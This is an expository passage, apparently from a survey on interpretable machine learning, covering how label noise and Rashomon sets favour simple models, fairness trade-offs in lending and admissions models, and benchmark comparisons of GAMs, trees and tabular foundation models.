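The first term on the left covers people the model got wrong and whose label stayed the same. The second covers people the model got right before their label flipped by chance. With ρ = 0.3, an error of 10% becomes 34% and an error of 14% becomes 35.6%, so a gap of 4 percentage points shrinks to 1.6.

Noise also makes each error rate harder to measure. On 1,000 test loans, chance typically shifts a measured error rate of 10% by about 0.9 points, and one of 34% by about 1.5 points. Before the flips, the gap between the two models was about four times the typical shift, and afterwards the two are about equal. The better model is still better, but the bank would need many more test loans to detect the difference.

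Label noise also affects which model class analysts choose. A flexible method overfits the flipped labels. The analyst notices this through cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) and switches to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues flipped labels at random in four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees as the noise increased. A simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio because extra levels of questions add bad trees much faster than good ones. They observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain conditions.

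Even if the true process is complicated, an analyst with noisy records of it will end up with a simple model, because there isn't enough data to support a complicated one. But with 100,000 test loans, chance would shift the measured error by only about 0.15 points. The gap of 1.6 points would then be obvious, and the bank might want the more complicated model.

In 2024, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculated how strongly noise favours simplicity. Averaged over the possible flips, a method that penalises size minimises

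ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·e + λ × (size of the model)

Subtracting ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ doesn't change which model minimizes the objective, so the method behaves as if it had correct labels and a penalty of λ / (1 − 2ρ). If λ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.3, the effective penalty is 0.025. An extra rule must then reduce the error on the true labels by at least 2.5 percentage points to be worth including, instead of 1.

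They also prove that the models that enter the Rashomon set because of noise are simpler than the best model for the correct labels, provided that this best model performs sufficiently worse than other models on the noisy labels. Boner and colleagues list eight data sets on reoffending and credit in their slides where a decision tree with four to ten leaves is as accurate as black-box models. This fits the theory, since chance plays a large part in whether someone reoffends or defaults.

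The formula is the same for two kinds of noise that affect the bank differently. The first is luck, as when one of two borrowers with identical files loses her job. The recorded outcomes are then real, and the simpler model makes only 1.6 more mistakes per 100 loans. The second is error in the records, as when a clerk marks a repaid loan as a default. The simpler model then makes 4 more mistakes per 100 loans about what borrowers actually did, but only 1.6 more when scored against the records.

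The tolerance has the same problem. With ρ = 0.3, a model within 2 points of the best on the recorded labels may be as much as 2 / 0.4 = 5 points worse on the correct labels.

### Where the noise argument stops

When labels have little noise, as in image recognition, the gaps between models don't shrink. Rudin notes that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent in such problems. Yet many networks can label images with about equal accuracy, so having many good models doesn't prove that a simple one exists. The theorem also requires simple models that come close to the good ones, and nobody has found a scorecard close to a good image classifier.

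Semenova and colleagues report that real data sets have between 8% and 38.5% label noise, so the argument would easily apply to many of them. But at least three of the five works they cite for this range concern images. A wrong label on a photograph is a recording error, so it is weak evidence about how much luck affects lending outcomes.

Noise may also differ between groups. Semenova and colleagues give each person x their own chance ρₓ of having a flipped label, so a mistake about that person has a weight of 1 − 2ρₓ. They prove that adding the same amount of noise for everyone still makes the loss more variable. However, uneven noise can cause models to be ranked in the wrong order. For example, a bank might lend to two equally large groups, with perfect records for group A but 40% of the labels flipped at random for group B.

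| Error rate | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, correct labels | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Model 2, correct labels | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Model 1, recorded labels | 10% | 45% | 27.5% |
| Model 2, recorded labels | 14% | 42% | 28% |

Model 2 makes far fewer real mistakes, but Model 1 looks slightly better in the records because mistakes about group B count for only a fifth as much. More records of the same kind would not correct this ranking. A simple model that leaves out whatever matters for group B could therefore appear to lose no accuracy.

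There is also a gap between the proofs, because the results on label noise are for a loss that counts mistakes, while the main theorem about simple models needs a smooth loss. Semenova and colleagues say they don't yet know how to extend the noise results to losses such as the exponential loss, where one badly misclassified person could determine which models belong to the Rashomon set. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

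### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Breiman's complaint that we can't tell from the data which model matches the data-generating process also applies when there are many good models. Rudin quotes a credit-scoring example from Hoadley, whose models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed the same on test data. His company could not tell from those results whether the last nine inputs had anything to do with default.

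The choice between equally accurate models can matter a great deal later. Suppose a bank sends reminder letters only to borrowers who pay late, and sends one after every late payment. A rule that refuses people with late payments and a rule that refuses people who received letters will agree about every past borrower. No test on the old records, including those held back for testing, can tell the rules apart, though a loan officer could explain the difference. If the bank then stops sending letters, the rule based on letters will approve new applicants with late payments.

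D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in deployment. Semenova and colleagues note that the paper gives examples from computer vision, language processing and healthcare, and that underspecification can produce large Rashomon sets. So although having many good models makes it likely that an interpretable one exists, it can also make it risky to choose a model by accuracy alone.

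Models in the set may already disagree about many people before deployment. Semenova and colleagues prove that if the best model has a training error of e, two models in the set disagree on average about at most this share of cases:

2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

With θ = 0.02, the upper limit is 25% when e is 10% and 50% when e is 34%, though the real figures may be much lower. In tests, adding noise increased disagreement on most of the 12 data sets.

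A larger set of equally good models does not necessarily mean more disagreement. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in one source of randomness, such as their starting weights or the order of the training examples. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. Networks that made the same prediction could also rely on different inputs, according to methods that score each input's contribution. The experiment compared the networks only on ordinary test data, so it doesn't measure how far they would diverge in use.

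Someone with outside knowledge therefore has to choose. In the example with the letters, someone who knows that late payments reflect a borrower's difficulties, while letters reflect the bank's own procedures, can choose between the models without losing any measured accuracy. Any model chosen from the Rashomon set performs at most θ worse than the best model on the training data.

### Listing the good models

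The bank can choose more easily if it can see the candidate models. Until recently, listing them was impractical even for small decision trees. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees up to four questions deep. In 2022, the TreeFARMS algorithm produced complete lists of good trees, but it often runs out of memory on larger problems. For GAMs, whose weights can vary continuously, other researchers sample from a region around the best weights instead.

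*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method for trees. Each tree's score is its number of training mistakes plus a penalty for each end point, so lower scores are better. PRAXIS first finds one good tree quickly and sets a limit slightly above its score. It then considers each possible opening question and quickly builds a reasonable tree for each of the two groups that the question creates. If the scores of these two trees add up to more than the limit, it discards the question. Otherwise, it repeats the process within each group.

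For example, suppose the first tree has an objective value of 200 and the tolerance is 3%, so the limit is 206. If PRAXIS asks about income, the quick trees for the two groups have values of 120 and 95. These total 215, so PRAXIS drops the question. If it asks about late payments, the values are 110 and 92. These total 202, so it keeps the question and allows trees for the first group to have values up to 206 − 92 = 114. If it later finds a tree for the second group with a value of 90, it raises the first group's limit to 116 and searches that group again.

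Every tree on the final list is within the budget, but the list may be incomplete. For the income question, there might have been better trees with a total of 205 that PRAXIS would never have found. Such misses seem rare in practice. On 22 data sets where Heile and colleagues could compare the results with a complete list, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the good trees on average.

It was also much faster, taking 35 seconds on a data set of 5,000 customers and 472 yes-or-no inputs, while the fastest complete method took more than 34 hours. Its running time grows with the number of good trees, so it can still be slow when the Rashomon set is enormous.

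With a list of the good trees, a loan officer doesn't have to state every requirement before training. The officer can keep only the trees that satisfy the debt rule or treat groups more equally, as Rudin proposed. The officer can also drop trees that use inputs they distrust, and look through the rest for one that makes sense to them. The bank can also count how many of the good trees would reject a particular applicant. If about half would, the decision depends on which tree the bank happens to choose.

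The guarantees for a smaller class hold if the bank filters the trees by a rule it set before seeing the data, but not if it browses thousands of trees and picks an appealing one. A lender could also use the list to find a tree that favours its own interests. Heile and colleagues tested how fast and complete their method is, but not whether experts choose well from its lists.

The list also contains only models that fit the records well. If no tree on a nearly complete list satisfies the debt rule, imposing the rule probably worsens the fit by more than the tolerance. For example, a pneumonia model in which asthma raises the predicted risk may fit the hospital records too poorly to be on the list. The doctors would then have to impose their rule and accept lower measured accuracy.

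## Theory of fairness: when the right model class helps and when it harms

A bank whose records contain past discrimination faces a choice like that of the doctors who overrule the asthma pattern. A narrow class of models may be fairer than one that contains the process behind the records, because the narrow class can't express the discrimination. But leaving out an input can also harm the group the bank wants to protect. Whether it helps or harms depends on why the input predicts the outcome.

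### Deleting race from a lending model

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine clerks who set the interest rate on a loan by the formula

y = β₀ − x₁ − z

Here β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's salary compared with the average, and z is race, coded as +1 for white applicants and −1 for non-white applicants. At the same salary, a non-white applicant pays 2 points more. A fair clerk would charge β₀ − x₁. The files also contain x₂, a measure of how wealthy the applicant's neighbourhood is. The clerks ignored x₂, but its correlation with race is r.

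Suppose the law forbids the bank to use race, so the bank deletes z and fits a linear model to the other inputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two groups be the same size, let each variable have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let salary be unrelated to race and neighbourhood. The best weight for x₂ is its covariance with the recorded rate, which is −r. The bank therefore learns

ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

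On average, x₂ is r for white applicants and −r for the others, so the gap between the groups is r × 2r = 2r². With r = 0.6, the gap falls from 2 to 0.72. The model now uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race, as some American banks did in redlining, when they denied loans to whole areas. It also treats some people unfairly in a new way. A white applicant from a poor neighbourhood with x₂ = −1 pays 0.6 points more than a fair clerk would charge, although no clerk ever took neighbourhood into account.

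If the bank allows only models that use salary, it learns β₀ − x₁, which is the fair rate.

| Inputs allowed | Gap between groups | Squared error on recorded rates | Squared error on fair rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, neighbourhood and race | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Salary and neighbourhood | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Salary only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two error columns rank the models in opposite orders. The class with all three inputs contains the true process behind the recorded rates, so it reproduces all of the discrimination. It would also do better on held-back loans, because the same clerks set those rates. The salary-only class is misspecified for the recorded rates but contains the process that should have produced them.

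Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, propose checking the data-generating process before judging any model. Their simplest measure takes the average recorded outcome for people with the same inputs, averages this within each group, and subtracts one group's result from the other's. They define it for yes-or-no outcomes, but the same calculation for the loan rates gives a gap of 0.72 with salary and neighbourhood as inputs and 0 with salary alone. A bank can therefore use the measure to find sets of inputs that produce a gap. But the measure uses only the records, so it can't show whether a gap comes from prejudice or from a real difference in risk.

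Restricting the class to salary worked because the bank knew that neighbourhood should not affect the rate. Grabowicz and colleagues' method doesn't need this knowledge. The bank first fits a model that includes race, then averages its predictions over the mix of races in the population. In the example, the first step gives neighbourhood a weight of zero, because it no longer stands in for race. The second step replaces race, z, with its average of 0, which leaves β₀ − x₁. If the clerks had considered neighbourhood for a reason unrelated to race, it would have kept the weight they gave it.

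The bank therefore has to use race in training to keep race and its proxies from influencing the final model. It also needs a first model that describes the clerks' behaviour well, so a well-specified class is a useful step towards a fair model here. The method assumes that the files contain everything that influenced both the inputs and the decisions.

Salary may reflect discrimination. Suppose x₁ = s + z, where s is skill, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to race. The recorded rates are then β₀ − s − 2z, with a gap of 4 between the groups. A salary-only model learns β₀ − 1.5x₁ and leaves a gap of 3. Grabowicz and colleagues would first correct the salary by modelling it from skill and race and averaging over race. They would then use the corrected salary to set the rate. This gives β₀ − s, but it requires a measure of skill, which the applicant's employer is more likely to have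 than the bank.

A reader can also miss discrimination in a short rule if they don't know how its inputs are related. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a hypothetical adoption agency that may consider whether a child is the same race as each parent, but not whether the parents are the same race as each other. Its rule accepts a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. The first half of the rule looks acceptable. But if a child matches both parents, the parents must match each other, so the whole rule accepts same-race couples and rejects all others.

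Logical facts of this kind can also rule out a common test for discrimination, which changes a person's recorded sex and checks whether the decision changes. If only women may take three months of parental leave, the test can't be applied to a woman who has taken it, because no man could have the same record.

### Predictors that the protected attribute does not affect

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use causal knowledge to decide which inputs a model may use. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group. To work out what would have been, they need a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each recorded fact arises from other facts and from unrecorded background factors U. For a protected attribute A, other inputs X and a prediction Ŷ, the condition is

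P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The arrow means that the analyst sets A to that value and lets the consequences follow. This takes three steps. The analyst infers the person's background factors from her file, changes her group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

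The simplest way to meet the condition is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. Changing the attribute doesn't change these variables, so it can't change the prediction. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, note that several later methods train on all the inputs instead, but don't guarantee that the models meet the condition.

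A model can also meet the fairness criterion by using race to correct another input. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. Leaving out race is unfair to them, because an insurer that uses only the colour of the car will overcharge them. Adding race to a linear model lets the insurer subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, which leaves the part that comes from aggressiveness.

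Kusner and colleagues' main example uses records of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from college grades and an admission test. They believe that race and sex affect all three, so none of the recorded inputs is allowed. They try two ways of deriving an input that is allowed. One assumes that a hidden variable, "knowledge", influences all the scores, and estimates it for each student. The other assumes that race and sex add a fixed amount to each score, subtracts that amount, and keeps the remainder. For example, a student with a college average of 3.3 from a group that averages 3.0 has a remainder of 0.3, so she ranks above a student with 3.5 from a group that averages 3.4, whose remainder is 0.1.

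| Model in Kusner and colleagues | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Remainders after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models have errors about 5% and 6% higher than the model with all inputs, but these errors are measured against first-year grades that the researchers consider biased. As with the loan rates, a model that predicts biased grades less accurately might better predict the grades students would get under fair conditions. Nobody has recorded those grades, so the experiment can't test this.

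### A causal model that data cannot confirm

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about what would have happened to a person are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable. For example, suppose half of each group gets a high test score. It could be that everyone would have had the same score in the other group, or that everyone would have had the opposite score. Both possibilities produce identical records, and even a hypothetical experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not distinguish them, because nobody would be in both groups at once. Yet a bank that approves people with high scores is counterfactually fair to everyone in the first case and to nobody in the second.

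*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) makes this point with continuous scores. Silva, who helped propose the original definition of counterfactual fairness, was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), which held that the definition amounts to requiring equal approval rates. The bank in the example approves half of each group in both worlds, so equal approval rates can't guarantee counterfactual fairness.

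The loan example depends on the same kind of assumption. If an applicant's race affects where she lives, the definition rules out the model that uses neighbourhood. But if her parents' race influenced both her own race and the neighbourhood where she grew up and still lives, her own race has no effect on her neighbourhood, and the redlining model passes. Kusner and colleagues would say that the bank has protected too few attributes, since protecting a person's race should normally mean protecting her mother's race too. Silva adds that the definition doesn't impose this choice, which is a value judgement for people to make.

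Dwork and colleagues warn that a blatantly unfair classifier can pass as fair if its owner pairs it with a suitable causal model, such as one contrived to use zip codes in place of race. They imagine an expert who can recognise such tricks, and prove that anyone could use the expert's verdicts to work out, at least roughly, which people the expert considers alike. So if readable models let a person reliably tell fair classifiers from unfair ones, that person must already have a standard, not supplied by the model, for who deserves the same treatment.

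Some uncertainty about the causal model is manageable. Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing causal models at once, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) covers cases where analysts know only some causal links. A bank can also exclude any input that it is confident race affects, without writing equations for everything else, but the law-school example shows that this may leave no inputs.

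### When a fair rule becomes a lottery

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that counterfactual fairness can hurt the people it should help. In their simulation of 100,000 college applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and can admit a fixed share of applicants. In this setting, a counterfactually fair college has to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score.

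To see why, suppose that strong scorers in group A have the highest chance of admission, 90%. In group B, such a person might have scored high with a probability of 60% and low with a probability of 40%. Fairness then requires

0.6 × d(B, high) + 0.4 × d(B, low) = 90%

where d is the chance of admission. Neither chance on the left can exceed 90%, so both must equal it. Low scorers in group B therefore have a 90% chance as well. If they too might have scored high or low in group A, the same argument shows that everyone in group A has a 90% chance. Adding an input that race doesn't affect, such as age, only allows the college to admit people by age.

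A different policy would admit more students from the disadvantaged group and also produce more graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that their example reflects a general problem with several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness. Under mild conditions, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies one of these definitions is worse than some other policy for everyone who values both graduation and diversity, however they weigh the two.

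But the lottery result depends on how race affects scores. If race lowers every score in one group by exactly c points, a college can satisfy the definition without a lottery by setting that group's pass mark c points lower. Kusner and colleagues make this assumption in the version of their law-school model that subtracts a fixed amount for race and sex. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant effects exceptional, since race probably affects different people's scores differently. That seems plausible, but data alone can't show whether the effect is constant. The same applicants and scores could therefore require either a separate pass mark for each group or a lottery, depending on which assumption is made.

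Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather write the college's aims into the objective than restrict the class of policies. The college would maximise the average over admitted students of

P(graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if from the disadvantaged group, otherwise 0)

where λ says how much it values diversity. This still takes causal knowledge, because the college has to predict what would happen to people it has never admitted. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) also finds cases where every policy that meets the counterfactual condition seems unfair, and looks for the fault in the objective.

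Silva does not address Nilforoshan and colleagues directly, but his answers to other critics suggest a reply. In his view, counterfactual fairness restricts what may go into a prediction, such as a student's expected grades, and leaves the college free to add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it decides whom to admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues impose the condition on the decisions. Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions avoids the lottery, but only by letting the college consider race in the final decision, so a fair prediction does not make that decision counterfactually fair.

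Silva considers another criticism better founded. Suppose customers' prejudice makes a business owner more likely to default. The default would be real, unlike the clerks' surcharge in the loan example, and a model that ignores the owner's group would understate the risk. The bank could lose money, and the owner could end up in debt. Silva replies that a higher risk does not make failure certain. The bank could still turn down extreme cases, and governments or charities could share the cost of failures outside the owner's control. This policy is reasonable, but it needs funding, which changing the model class cannot provide.

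### How simplification can harm the disadvantaged group

Leaving out neighbourhood made the loan rates fairer, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that leaving out inputs can also reduce fairness. They assume that an applicant's chance of success depends on her file and not on her group, but that fewer people in the disadvantaged group have promising files. Their simple models sort applicants into categories by fixing some inputs and ignoring the others, as a decision tree does, and assign everyone in a category its average chance of success.

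Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In both groups, applicants with strong records succeed 80% of the time and those with weak records 40% of the time.

| | Strong records | Weak records | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 | 25 | 70% |
| Group B | 25 | 75 | 50% |

A bank that looks at the applicant's record learns nothing more from the applicant's group. If it leaves out the record to simplify its model, it gives everyone a 60% chance, and group membership becomes informative. A bank that cares only about success will then want to rate members of A at 70% and members of B at 50%. Strong applicants in B, whose real chance is 80%, would be rated at 50% because the model leaves out their records.

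Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when a model ignores group membership and puts people with different chances in the same category, adding group membership makes the model more accurate and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of approvals. Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays can no longer show their ability, and the college gains a reason to use students' backgrounds to guess how well they write. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records, perhaps because employers began to use race to guess who had a record.

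They also prove that for every simple model, there is a more complicated one that does at least as well on both success and the disadvantaged group's share for any number of approvals, and better on both for some number. The bank in the example could rank its applicants in three ways if it had 100 loans to give out.

| Ranking | Expected successes | Approvals from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal, so a lottery | 60 | 50 |
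| Strong applicants from B first, then a lottery | 63 | 57 |
| All strong records first | 80 | 25 |

The second ranking beats the plain lottery on both measures. The third is by far the most accurate, but it approves half as many people from group B as the lottery does, so the theorem doesn't mean that the most accurate model is the most equal. The second ranking also explicitly favours group B, which the law may forbid when the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan respond that the groups could instead differ in region or schooling, which selectors often consider, and that lawmakers should know what is lost when they ban the use of group membership.

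Their definition of simplicity also excludes some rules that are easy to read. Anyone can follow the rule "strong applicants from B first, then everyone else", but it isn't simple in their sense because no fixed set of inputs defines "everyone else". They acknowledge that other definitions might lead to different results. A GAM, for instance, can give nearly every applicant a different score instead of sorting people into a few categories.

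The harm comes from grouping people whose true chances differ. In the example, a model that uses only the record avoids this, even with a single input. A readable class that contains the true process therefore avoids the problem. A limit such as "at most four questions" may cause the problem if a fifth fact about applicants also matters, and it will most harm people in the disadvantaged group for whom that fact is favourable.

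Neighbourhood in the first example and the record in this one are both correlated with group membership, and both make a model more accurate on the bank's files. But neighbourhood predicted the recorded rates only because the clerks had discriminated, while the record predicts success itself. A bank that removes every input correlated with race will lose both. *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks* (Grabowicz, 2022) describes an employer with the same problem. Whether applicants went to a public or a private college is only a proxy for race, but whether they have a two-year or a four-year degree may matter for the job, and the employer has to know what the job requires to tell the two inputs apart.

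### Why a correct model can have unequal error rates

Suppose the bank keeps the record in its model and approves exactly the applicants with strong records. Its model now matches the data-generating process, and the outcomes are real successes and failures rather than clerks' opinions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, succeeds | 60 | 20 |
| Approved, fails | 15 | 5 |
| Refused, would have succeeded | 10 | 30 |
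| Refused, would have failed | 15 | 45 |
| Eventual failures approved | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Eventual successes refused | 10 of 70 (14%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Like the calibrated classifier described at the start, this model has unequal error rates. It approves half of the people in A who would fail but only a tenth of those in B, and it rejects far more of the people in B who would succeed.

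No other model can fully avoid this conflict. In any group, let p be the share who would succeed, t the share of those people whom the bank approves, q the share of eventual failures it approves, and v the share of approved applicants who succeed. Approved successes make up t·p of the group and approved failures q·(1 − p). Since v is the first divided by the sum of the two,

q = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

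For group A this gives 0.857 × 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.5, and for group B it gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1. If the bank makes t and v the same in both groups but p differs, q must differ too, unless the bank approves nobody who would succeed or nobody who would fail. Kusner and colleagues note that several researchers found such conflicts independently, including Chouldechova and a team that included Kleinberg and Mullainathan.

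The bank could equalise the error rates, for example, by approving about 48 of the 75 strong applicants in group A, chosen by lottery, along with all 25 strong applicants and about 18 of the 75 weak ones in group B. In each group, it would then approve 55% of the applicants who would succeed and 32% of those who would fail. But 80% of the approved applicants in A would succeed, compared with only 63% in B. The bank would also refuse some people in A with strong records while approving people in B with weak ones.

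The conflict shrinks as outcomes become easier to predict. The middle factor in the formula falls from 0.25 when v is 0.8 to about 0.01 when v is 0.99, which makes q close to zero in both groups. The conflict is therefore most severe for outcomes that depend heavily on luck, such as default and reoffending, where Rudin also expects simple models to match complicated ones. A bank may lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model and still be unable to satisfy every measure of fairness.

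Kusner and colleagues respond to the conflict by changing what the model should predict. If group membership affects success, they would predict only the part of the recorded outcome that group membership doesn't cause. If their causal model is right, that part is equally common in both groups, and the conflict disappears. In the example, only a quarter of group B have strong records. If the reason is poorer schooling that results from discrimination, they would not use the record as it stands, although it predicts success equally well in both groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that ignoring the record would deprive the strong applicants in B of their best evidence. Comparing each applicant with others in her own group would preserve some of that evidence, but the bank would have to use group membership.

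## Experiments on accuracy: restricted against flexible models

The accuracy a bank loses by choosing a readable model depends on its data, and theory can only suggest when the loss should be small. To measure the loss, researchers train restricted and flexible models on the same records and compare their errors on records not used in training.

### Credit scoring at Fair, Isaac

In his comment on Breiman, Hoadley gives more detail about the scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. The scorecard used 27 of the 36 available inputs and had 162 weights. He expected it to miss interactions between inputs, so he tried adding small adjustments for particular groups of customers. None of them improved its predictions on the test data, so he found no evidence that the scorecard's additive form made it less accurate on this data set.

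Sparsity did reduce accuracy. A typical scorecard at the company had about 15 inputs, and Hoadley's larger one beat a smaller, more traditional one on four test samples. Three of these samples came from one, two and three years later, which makes the result unusually convincing, because customers change and a model that does well on a random sample of current customers can fail on next year's. The comparison with the neural network is weaker evidence. It used only the first test sample, which Hoadley had also consulted while choosing inputs and trying adjustments, and he doesn't report the size of the difference.

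A scorecard of this kind also relies on a lot of work to prepare its inputs. In Hoadley's simplified example of the company's method, a customer's file holds 24 numbers, the monthly bills and payments for a year. The engineers turned these into hundreds of more meaningful inputs, such as how many times in the last six months the customer was more than two months behind. Hoadley suspects that some of these inputs stand in for the interactions that an additive model leaves out. The example fits Rudin's claim that simple methods do well when the inputs are meaningful and the analyst has prepared them carefully. A benchmark that gives every method the same raw columns may therefore underrate scorecards.

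Others in credit scoring came to similar views. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that new classifiers had brought little practical progress, and added that the nature of credit scoring pushes practitioners towards simple techniques. Fahner (2013), in *Imposing Domain Knowledge on Algorithmic Learning*, speaking for FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac), says lenders want accurate predictions, insight into the fitted relationships, and the ability to impose their own knowledge before they use a model. He thinks flexible learning methods neglect the last, so lenders may be unable to use them for some scores, however accurate they are. FICO sells credit scores, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

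In the credit files of Blattner and colleagues, a linear regression performed clearly worse than boosted trees, but the regression had only five straight-line effects, which makes its model class much narrower than one with 162 separate weights.

### Additive models against boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran a broader test of additive models, comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven other common methods on 20 public tabular data sets. Half of the tasks were binary classification and half were regression. The other methods were linear models, single decision trees, random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The hyperparameter search and cross-validation took 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular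 data.

The extensive tuning makes this a fairer test than many. However, the conclusion is only that a more readable model isn't always less accurate, which could be true even if black boxes won on many data sets. The test also used only twenty data sets, and one of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, had helped create one of the GAMs.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a GAM on 300 data sets from the TALENT benchmark, which includes results for about thirty other methods. Their GAM has curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs. It ranked 11th of 29 methods on regression and 7th of 32 on classification, both binary and multiclass. They used the same settings throughout, so careful tuning can't explain its rank.

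Their model is much harder to read than you would expect from its name. It has a surface for every pair of inputs, so 30 inputs give 435 surfaces, whereas Caruana and colleagues kept only ten pairs in their pneumonia model. Some of the curves and surfaces also bend sharply where there are no data. The ranking therefore shows that additive models with pairwise terms can be accurate, but a bank would still have to find out how much accuracy it loses by keeping only as many pairs as a person can look at.

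Exact decision trees have also been tested on many data sets, though only against other readable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran nine readable methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 classification data sets. In regression, symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and GAMs built from boosted trees usually performed best. The seven classification methods, which included boosted GAMs, logistic regression, ordinary trees and GOSDT's exact trees, had no stable ranking. Statistics such as the number of inputs or the imbalance between the categories didn't help predict which method would do best.

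So a bank can't choose the right readable class from general features of its data. It has to try several classes or know something about how borrowers get into difficulty. Billa and colleagues also removed data sets that other researchers had simulated from exact equations of physics, because these would favour methods able to reproduce the equations. A well-specified class would exist by construction for such data, so a bank could learn little about its own records from the results.

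### When new cases fall outside the records

Ordinary benchmarks draw the test cases from the same population as the training data. A restricted class might be more useful when the two populations differ, because its assumptions still apply where there are no records. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by removing a connected region from the middle of each data set, training on the rest and testing on the removed region. A search procedure chose regions where other models predicted poorly. They compared their GAM with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, using R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than always predicting the average scores below 0.

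Both models usually got worse inside the holes, but the GAM declined less on 18 of the 22 data sets in the final comparison. On average, its R² fell 0.25 less than LightGBM's. That average is misleading because two data sets, one on laptop prices and a financial one named "treasury", account for about three fifths of the net difference. The median advantage was 0.12, which is still substantial. On one data set about weather forecasts, the GAM's R² fell 0.67 more than LightGBM's.

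This is some of the best evidence that a few weak assumptions, such as smoothness and limited interactions, can make up for missing records. All 22 tasks were regressions, so the result may not carry over to classifiers. Dimitriadis and colleagues also assume that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same where records are missing as elsewhere. A bank that lends to a new age group might reasonably assume this, but a hospital that stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care could not, because its decision would change the relation.

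### Foundation models for tables

Since the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, a new type of black box, the tabular foundation model, has overtaken boosted trees. It is a neural network that its designers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. A bank, for example, can then give it a table of past loans and a new applicant's file, and the network returns a prediction without further training. TabPFN, which introduced the approach, could handle only small tables at first.

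In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the artificial tables with a program that draws a random diagram of causes, in which arrows lead from some variables to others and never form a loop. The program calculates each variable from its causes with a randomly chosen function, which may be smooth or have jumps. It then picks some variables as inputs and one as the outcome, hides the others, and throws away tables whose outcome the inputs can't predict. The first stage of training uses 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each.

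In effect, the network learns which processes are likely to have generated a table and bases its predictions on them. This resembles Wilson's soft bias, since the network gives more weight to some processes without excluding the rest. It uses very general knowledge, such as that some facts cause others and that some categories are rare, but nothing about loans. The method doesn't prevent the predicted risk from falling as debt rises. Nobody can write the model down as a rule for applicants either, since each prediction depends on a large network and on all the past loans in the table.

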